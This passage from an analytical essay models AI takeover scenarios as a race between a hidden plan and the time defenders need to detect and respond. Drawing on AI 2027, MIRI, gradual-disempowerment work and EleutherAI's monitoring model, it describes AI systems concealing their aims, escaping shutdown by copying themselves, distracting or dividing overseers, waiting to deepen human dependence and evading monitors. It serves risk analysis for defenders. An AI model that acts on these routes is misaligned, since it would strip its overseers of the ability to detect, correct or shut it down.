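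The 43% figure assumes that the chance of detection per day is the same at any speed. Suppose instead that a thinking step leaves the same number of signs however quickly the planner finishes it. At s = 10, the first thinking step takes 0.3 days instead of 3, but it is still as likely to expose the plan as 3 days at normal speed. The defenders have to notice the plan by day 2.8, so they also have 2.5 days of step B. Their chance of detecting it is therefore the same as over 5.5 ordinary days, which is 1 − e^(−5.5/5), or 67%.

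The defenders therefore regain more than half of what they lost to the planner's speed if the planner acts hastily. They would regain all of it only if haste cut the average detection time from 5 days to 1.4. That could happen with a planner as crude as Slammer, but a more careful one could think quickly and still act slowly.

### Can AI make the defenders faster?

Defenders can use AI too. The table shows what they would gain against the invented plan at ten times human speed:

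| Defenders' improvement | Chance of stopping the plan |
|---|---|
| None | 43% |
| Response takes 5 days instead of 10 | 79% |
| Detection takes 1 day on average instead of 5 | 94% |
| Both | over 99.9% |

The table compares a fivefold improvement in D with a twofold improvement in R, so it doesn't show that improving detection is the better choice. Halving D would raise the defenders' chance of success only to 67%. Faster detection also stops helping if the planner hides enough of the work. With a V of 9 days and a 10-day response, the defenders lose even if they notice the plan immediately. Shortening the response to 5 days would give them a 55% chance.

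AI will probably speed up some stages of the response more than others. Attribution takes 4 of the 10 days and is mostly reading and comparing records. Hugging Face has used AI to analyse an attack in hours instead of the usual days. If AI made attribution ten times as fast, R would fall to 6.4 days and the defenders' chance would rise to 72%. If it also made the one-day action stage ten times as fast, R would fall to 5.5 days and the chance would rise to 77%.

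The remaining stages (notification, authority, decision and effect) take 5 days in total. An AI can draft a warning in seconds, but somebody has to read it, believe it and have the power to act. Faster software doesn't shorten these delays, so they help the planner just as step B helps the defenders. Giving permission in advance would remove the two-day authority stage, cutting R to 3.5 days and raising the chance to 84%.

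If both sides could think instantly, the outcome would depend on whether the planner's physical steps took longer than the delays in detection and response that faster thinking can't remove. The invented defenders would do well, because they would have 12 days and need 5 to respond. Against something like Slammer, they would lose if even one person had to approve the response. Slammer's investigators concluded that only automatic defences could deal with a threat that fast.

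Blocking the channel Slammer used would have done little harm if the alarm had been false, because that channel carried hardly any legitimate traffic. If the worm had used the channel for web pages, blocking it might have done more damage than the worm did.

When customers use GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's software now checks the model's reasoning and actions and automatically halts anything that may be unauthorised. In ChatGPT, the user may then have to review the action before the model continues. Because this review comes after the stop, a slow reviewer delays the user's work but not the stop. OpenAI acknowledges that these checks sometimes interrupt legitimate tasks. In tests that told the model to evade monitoring, OpenAI also found Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than its predecessor's.

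Somebody also has to judge whether the defenders' AI is right. The outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack had transcripts about as long as 10,000 novels and used $400,000 worth of AI to analyse them. Albergotti (2026) reports in *Humans can’t fight AI with AI* that the AI analysts sometimes took the attackers' side. One did not clearly identify an agent's use of stolen credentials as malicious. A second suggested that the first had been too harsh, partly because the attacker had "approval from the board", which was in fact the message board where the agents were planning the attack.

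Albergotti takes this as evidence that AI can't yet be relied on to counter AI. The test was hard and done in a hurry with general-purpose models, and the investigators caught these errors. But such errors would be dangerous in a monitor that nobody had time to check. If an AI monitor cut average detection time to one day but such errors made it fail to report one hostile plan in five, the defenders' chance of success would be 75% instead of 94%. A faster monitor could not raise that chance above 80%.

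## Takeover scenarios that strain the comparison

The invented plan starts on a known day, has a fixed deadline, and doesn't affect how quickly the people trying to stop it work. Published takeover scenarios tend to break at least one of those assumptions.

### Four scenarios and what decides them

In the "race" ending of AI 2027, a 2025 scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, people notice the problem early enough to act. In September 2027, monitoring at the fictional company OpenBrain shows that its best AI keeps thinking about deception and takeover, even when its work doesn't call for it. Safety researchers write a memo, and in October a whistleblower leaks it to a newspaper. A committee of company and government representatives then votes 6–4 to keep using the AI, because the evidence is inconclusive and a Chinese rival is only two months behind. In November the AI finishes a successor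 that serves its own aims. According to the scenario, December is "probably the last month in which humans had any plausible chance" of controlling their future. A sudden attack kills almost everyone in mid-2030.

In this scenario, V is about four months and D is less than one month. The attack comes about two and a half years after the point of no return, so measuring the plan up to the attack would make it seem that the defenders had almost three years. The committee's vote decides the outcome. If two members had switched sides, the result would have been reversed, and people keep control in the scenario's other ending, which branches off at the same vote.

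AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) changes two of these assumptions by giving OpenBrain closer rivals and an AI that prepares for being shut down. The memo appears at the end of September, and in late October the US president orders the company to stop every running copy. The order comes too late, because a copy has already reached China in early October without anyone in the United States noticing. The defenders detect the danger and act within about a month, but a shutdown would have worked only in the first days after the memo.

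MIRI's scenario is a covert first strike. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a much slower alternative, in which people lose influence bit by bit as AI replaces them in the economy, culture and government.

| Scenario | What stays hidden | Visible time before the point of no return | Human reaction | Assumption that decides the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race ending | The AI's aims, until September 2027 | About four months | A committee votes to continue | People detect the danger but don't act |
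| Competing AIs | The AI's aims, then the escape of a copy | For a shutdown, several days | A shutdown order after about a month | The response no longer works |
| Covert first strike | All the preparation | None | None in time | The preparation doesn't leak |
| Gradual disempowerment | Very little | Years | People adapt and fail to coordinate | Nobody can say when the danger starts or when it is too late |

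The writers chose these dates and reactions, so the table shows why each story ends as it does, not how likely that ending is. AI 2027 compares guessing such a capable AI's strategy to predicting the moves of a much better chess player. MIRI calls predicting the details of a takeover "a relatively doomed venture".

For the race ending and the competing AIs, the comparison works normally once V stops at the right deadline. The other two are harder.

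### When nothing shows until the end

If nobody sees anything before the attack, V is zero and the comparison trivially implies that the plan succeeds at any thinking speed. The real disagreement is about whether such large preparations could stay hidden.

MIRI thinks much of the work in an AI takeover would be reading, planning and running simulations. If the AI needed human help, it could pay people for tasks without revealing their purpose. MIRI also expects the physical work to go quickly, and points out that algae, which behave like tiny solar-powered factories, can double their numbers in less than a day. It expects the AI to need people to keep things running only briefly, if at all, since people will probably have already handed over much of their infrastructure.

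Sceptics reply that developing new technology takes factories, raw materials, permits, skilled workers and repeated testing as well as intelligence. The F-35 fighter took about fifteen years to go from initial design to large-scale production, and a new chip factory takes years to build. The algae show that fast growth is physically possible, but not that anyone could design an equally fast machine that works the first time.

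People are the hardest part of a large operation to keep quiet. Suppose each worker on a secret project has a 0.5% chance per year of realising what it is for and convincing somebody who can stop it. Over three years, a project with 10 workers has a 14% chance of discovery, and one with 200 workers has a 95% chance. MIRI's answer is, in effect, that most of the 200 would never learn enough to expose the project. If only one in twenty learned enough, the chance would fall to 14%.

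AI 2027 offers the sceptics a different answer, in which the AI doesn't need to hide the building work. The American and Chinese governments each want to outproduce the other, so they set up special economic zones with few regulations and let AI run the factories. By the end of 2028 the zones are making a million robots a month. Everybody can see the many permits, sites and workers, but the AI keeps the purpose of the building work secret.

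That makes the objection about permits much weaker, but the objection about time still holds. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, by one of the scenario's co-authors, puts the earliest date for a move against humans at about 2030, once AI has automated enough of the economy to survive without them. An AI that still needed people to run its power stations would have a strong reason to wait. It would also have to keep their trust for years, which might be harder than the race ending makes it look, because in that ending the worried insiders have already lost the vote.

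### When people can see the decline but nobody sounds an alarm

Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies and governments serve people partly because they need people's participation. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI does the work, that need disappears, and so does much of the pressure to keep people well off and give them a say.

This can happen without anyone intending it. A company that insists on human decisions loses business to one that doesn't, and a government that relies on human officials falls behind its rivals. Attempts to fix one part of the problem can make another worse. If a state taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income, people can still buy things, but they now rely on the state for money even though it no longer needs them. The paper compares this to countries that live on oil revenue and so have less reason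 to listen to their citizens.

The decline might even be pleasant in its milder version, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, because people would get richer while their share of economic and political power shrank. In absolute disempowerment, they would struggle to meet basic needs because AI systems would outbid them for land and energy.

The comparison fails here as it stands. V has no beginning because, as in Kokotajlo's examples, no plan is needed. D may have no end, because people could notice every change without deciding that any one of them needed to be stopped. When Kulveit and colleagues wrote their paper, labour's share of US output had stayed near 60% for over a century. If it fell to 40%, the figure would be public, but economists would still argue about whether it was an emergency.

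Experts haven't agreed on what to look for. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes discussion of loss of control as "both diverse and divided". *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that armed forces might not detect small losses of control until they have already given up their authority. It calls for researchers to define gradual disempowerment formally so that they can track it over time.

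Researchers have begun to measure how AI assistants might disempower people. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) analysed real conversations with AI assistants and found people treating the AI as an authority, and apparently following its scripts for personal decisions word for word. In user feedback data, conversations with the potential to disempower people became more common over time, though the researchers don't know why. A trend like this can trigger an alarm only after somebody sets a threshold.

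A different definition would make the comparison usable again. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) puts human influence on a scale from 1 to 0 and counts its loss as permanent only when people have no realistic way to restore it. The point of no return is when the loss becomes permanent, and defenders could decide in advance what level of influence should trigger an alarm.

Suppose people's influence starts at 1, falls by 0.04 a year, and can't be restored once it drops to 0.4, which happens in year 15. If reform takes six years, the alarm has to sound by year 9, when influence is at 0.64. But reform would probably take longer when people have less influence. If it takes six years divided by the level of influence at the time of the alarm, the deadline moves to just before year 7, when influence is still at 0.73, so even an alarm set at 0.7, which looks cautious, would sound too late.

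*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) describes another slow route, in which separate AI-related disruptions gradually weaken democratic institutions, markets and social trust. Each disruption could have its own V, D and R. Even if people responded to each one in time, the accumulated damage could leave society too fragile to survive the next, so the comparison would have to include that damage as well.

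Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that people wouldn't put up with the decline described in the gradual scenarios. He objects that these scenarios include feedback that worsens the decline but leave out feedback that would slow it, such as strikes, protests and new political movements. He also expects Europe, China and the United States to adopt AI at different speeds and under different rules, which makes a uniform worldwide decline less likely. These differences could also let some countries see the damage elsewhere before it reaches them.

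Jedlička's historical examples only partly support his argument. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, so they had noticed the threat, but he concedes that the direct effects of such revolts were often short-lived. Kulveit and colleagues add that a state with AI-run police and surveillance might shut down unrest before it had any effect. Resistance makes it more likely that somebody raises the alarm, but it doesn't guarantee an effective response.

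### When the plan slows the defenders down

So far, D and R have depended only on the defenders, as with the six weeks the café owner needs to block a new branch. A hostile AI might be able to change both. MIRI suggests that if an AI did anything visible before it was ready, it would probably be trying to cause chaos or distract important people.

In the scenario from AI Futures Project, the US government has two rival AIs examine each other. Each casts doubt on the other, and the human scientists can't be sure which one is lying. China's experts then read the published results with help from an AI that is secretly on the suspect's side. They conclude that the Americans had political reasons for the shutdown, which leaves the defenders divided over whether there is a threat.

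A takeover through human dependence on AI happens more slowly. In AI 2027, powerful people in Washington are talking to the AI for hours a day by the end of 2027. Losing it would soon feel to them "as disabling as having to work without a laptop". They could still switch it off, but they have less and less reason to.

Suppose a distraction raises the average detection time for the invented plan from 5 days to 10, and disagreement lengthens the response from 10 days to 14. The defenders' chance of stopping the plan falls from 86% to 45%, even though every step of the plan takes as long as before.

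Interfering with the defenders can also backfire. If they could recognise the distraction as hostile, and it began six days before the rest of the visible stage, V would rise to 26 days and their chance of stopping the plan would recover to 70%. The distraction would have to begin 14 days early for their chance to recover fully.

V > D + R is still the right comparison, but D and R must be the detection and response times defenders would have while this particular plan was working against them. Response times from ordinary accidents, or from rehearsals in which everybody agrees on the facts, will be too short. Defenders can limit the damage by keeping at least one response that needs neither the AI's advice nor the consent of many other people. OpenBrain's safety team proposes something like this when it asks to bring back the company's previous model. That would have been fairly easy in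 September 2027 but harder a year later, when much of the economy would have depended on the new model.

### When the planner is willing to wait

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, writing for IAI, takes the argument from dependence much further by imagining an AI that spends decades earning trust and becoming part of power grids, banks, hospitals and government. By the time it acts, people have forgotten how to manage without it and can barely resist. AI 2027 describes a shorter wait. Its final AI holds back for longer than people would expect because more power improves its odds, and people trust it more with each week that passes without incident.

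If this is right, a plan's total length can matter even when nothing leaks, because waiting makes R longer. Suppose the invented planner has finished preparing but waits before starting the 20-day visible stage. Each month of waiting makes people more dependent on the AI and adds a day to R. The plan also has a 1% chance of leaking each week.

| Length of the wait | Response time | Chance of a leak during the wait | Defenders' chance of stopping the plan |
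|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 days | 0% | 86% |
| 5 months | 15 days | 20% | 70% |
| 10 months | 20 days | 35% | 35% |
| 20 months | 30 days | 58% | 58% |

Once the planner has waited ten months, the response takes as long as the whole visible stage, so the defenders can stop the plan only if it leaks. Waiting longer gains the planner nothing and gives the plan more time to leak. At a leak rate of 0.1% a week, a ten-month wait would leave the defenders only a 4% chance of stopping the plan. Waiting helps the planner if people's dependence on AI grows faster than the risk of a leak.

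Yampolskiy's AI would need a very low leak rate to keep its plan secret for decades, and it would also have to survive that long. Developers replace their models every few months, so the AI would have to pass its aims on to its successors, which could expose it.

### Does misbehaviour show up in time?

A 2026 model from EleutherAI, a nonprofit AI research group, describes this process. It divides the AI labour that goes into building the next generation of AI into cooperative work, which helps people oversee later systems, and uncooperative work, which makes those systems harder to oversee. Each kind tends to produce more of itself, and cooperative work also produces some uncooperative work by accident.

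Developers look for misbehaviour and fix what they find, while uncooperative AI gets better at hiding. AI systems also become harder to check simply because there are more of them doing more complicated things. The model treats this as a contest between two accumulated stocks:

share of misbehaviour covered = monitoring ÷ (monitoring + evasion)

The uncooperative share of the labour then moves towards its share of new production:

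rate of change = 1.75 × (uncooperative share of new production − current uncooperative share)

The rate is per unit of growth in AI labour, not per month, so a faster boom in AI development follows the same path in less time.

The central estimate starts with 5% of the labour uncooperative and developers able to see half of that. If safety work doesn't change, the uncooperative share rises and settles at about 25%, well above the model's 10% threshold for high risk. At that level, under the central estimates, 100 units of labour include 25 uncooperative units, which reproduce themselves, and 75 cooperative units, which accidentally produce about 5 more uncooperative ones, making 30. Developers catch and fix about 19% of those, leaving 24. They discard some of the caught work, which reduces total labour to about 96, so the uncooperative share stays at about 25%.

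This outcome is far from certain. When EleutherAI varied the main estimates at random, about 35% of the simulated futures stayed below the 10% line. Roughly tripling the monitoring would also keep the central case below that line.

The model partly supports Yampolskiy's critics. Uncooperative AI has to operate for a while before it can develop better ways to hide, so observed misbehaviour usually rises along with the real amount. When AI labour first matches human labour, 60% of the simulated futures turn out well if observed misbehaviour is no higher than today, compared with 29% if it is higher. A sudden change for the worse causes an especially clear bump in observed misbehaviour, which fits the warning signs in AI 2027.

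But a good record is weak evidence of safety. For every good future in the simulations, there was a bad one in which observed misbehaviour stayed within two percentage points of the good one's indefinitely. Warning signs also have to appear early enough for developers to respond. Among the simulated futures in which the uncooperative share eventually passed 20%, the fastest quarter passed it within about five months of AI labour matching human labour. Judging by Anthropic's audits of its own models, developers halve a known kind of misbehaviour roughly every four months. In five months they would remove about 58% of the misbehaviour they already knew about, and they would still be discovering other kinds.

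This again compares V with D + R, but D is now the delay in measuring misbehaviour and R is the delay in correcting it. EleutherAI wants to turn the model into an early-warning system but says it hasn't built one yet. The current version assumes that policy never changes, so it can't estimate how quickly a government or company would react to a warning.

David Johnston, the main author, warns that better evidence "could readily overturn" several of the model's most important numbers. He assumed that uncooperative AI is twice as good at evasion as cooperative AI is at monitoring, but sees no strong reason why the ratio shouldn't be ten. He also counted all of today's misbehaviour as the kind that spreads to later systems, although most of it isn't. If only a tenth of it spreads, the uncooperative share ends up at about 1.5% instead of 25%. But if the rates at which misbehaviour arises and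 spreads fluctuate instead of staying constant, the proportion of good futures could fall from 35% to as low as 20%.

A perfectly patient AI would be a harder problem than any of these. The model is based on systems that misbehave some of the time, and an AI that behaved well until its last day would add no incidents to the count. EleutherAI's *When AI builds AI, will we maintain control?* answers that "unless it can hide perfectly, we will get some information". This reply is reasonable if the AI has to tamper with its successors, because auditors can retest old models with newer tools and may find what they missed. It is much weaker if the AI can do good work and wait for people to hand over control.

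In that case there may be nothing to detect, and the defenders' best option is to stop R from growing. EleutherAI suggests doing this by building new AI with older systems that people understand better, instead of always using the latest. This would slow developers somewhat, but give them more time to find out what a new model was like before they came to depend on it.
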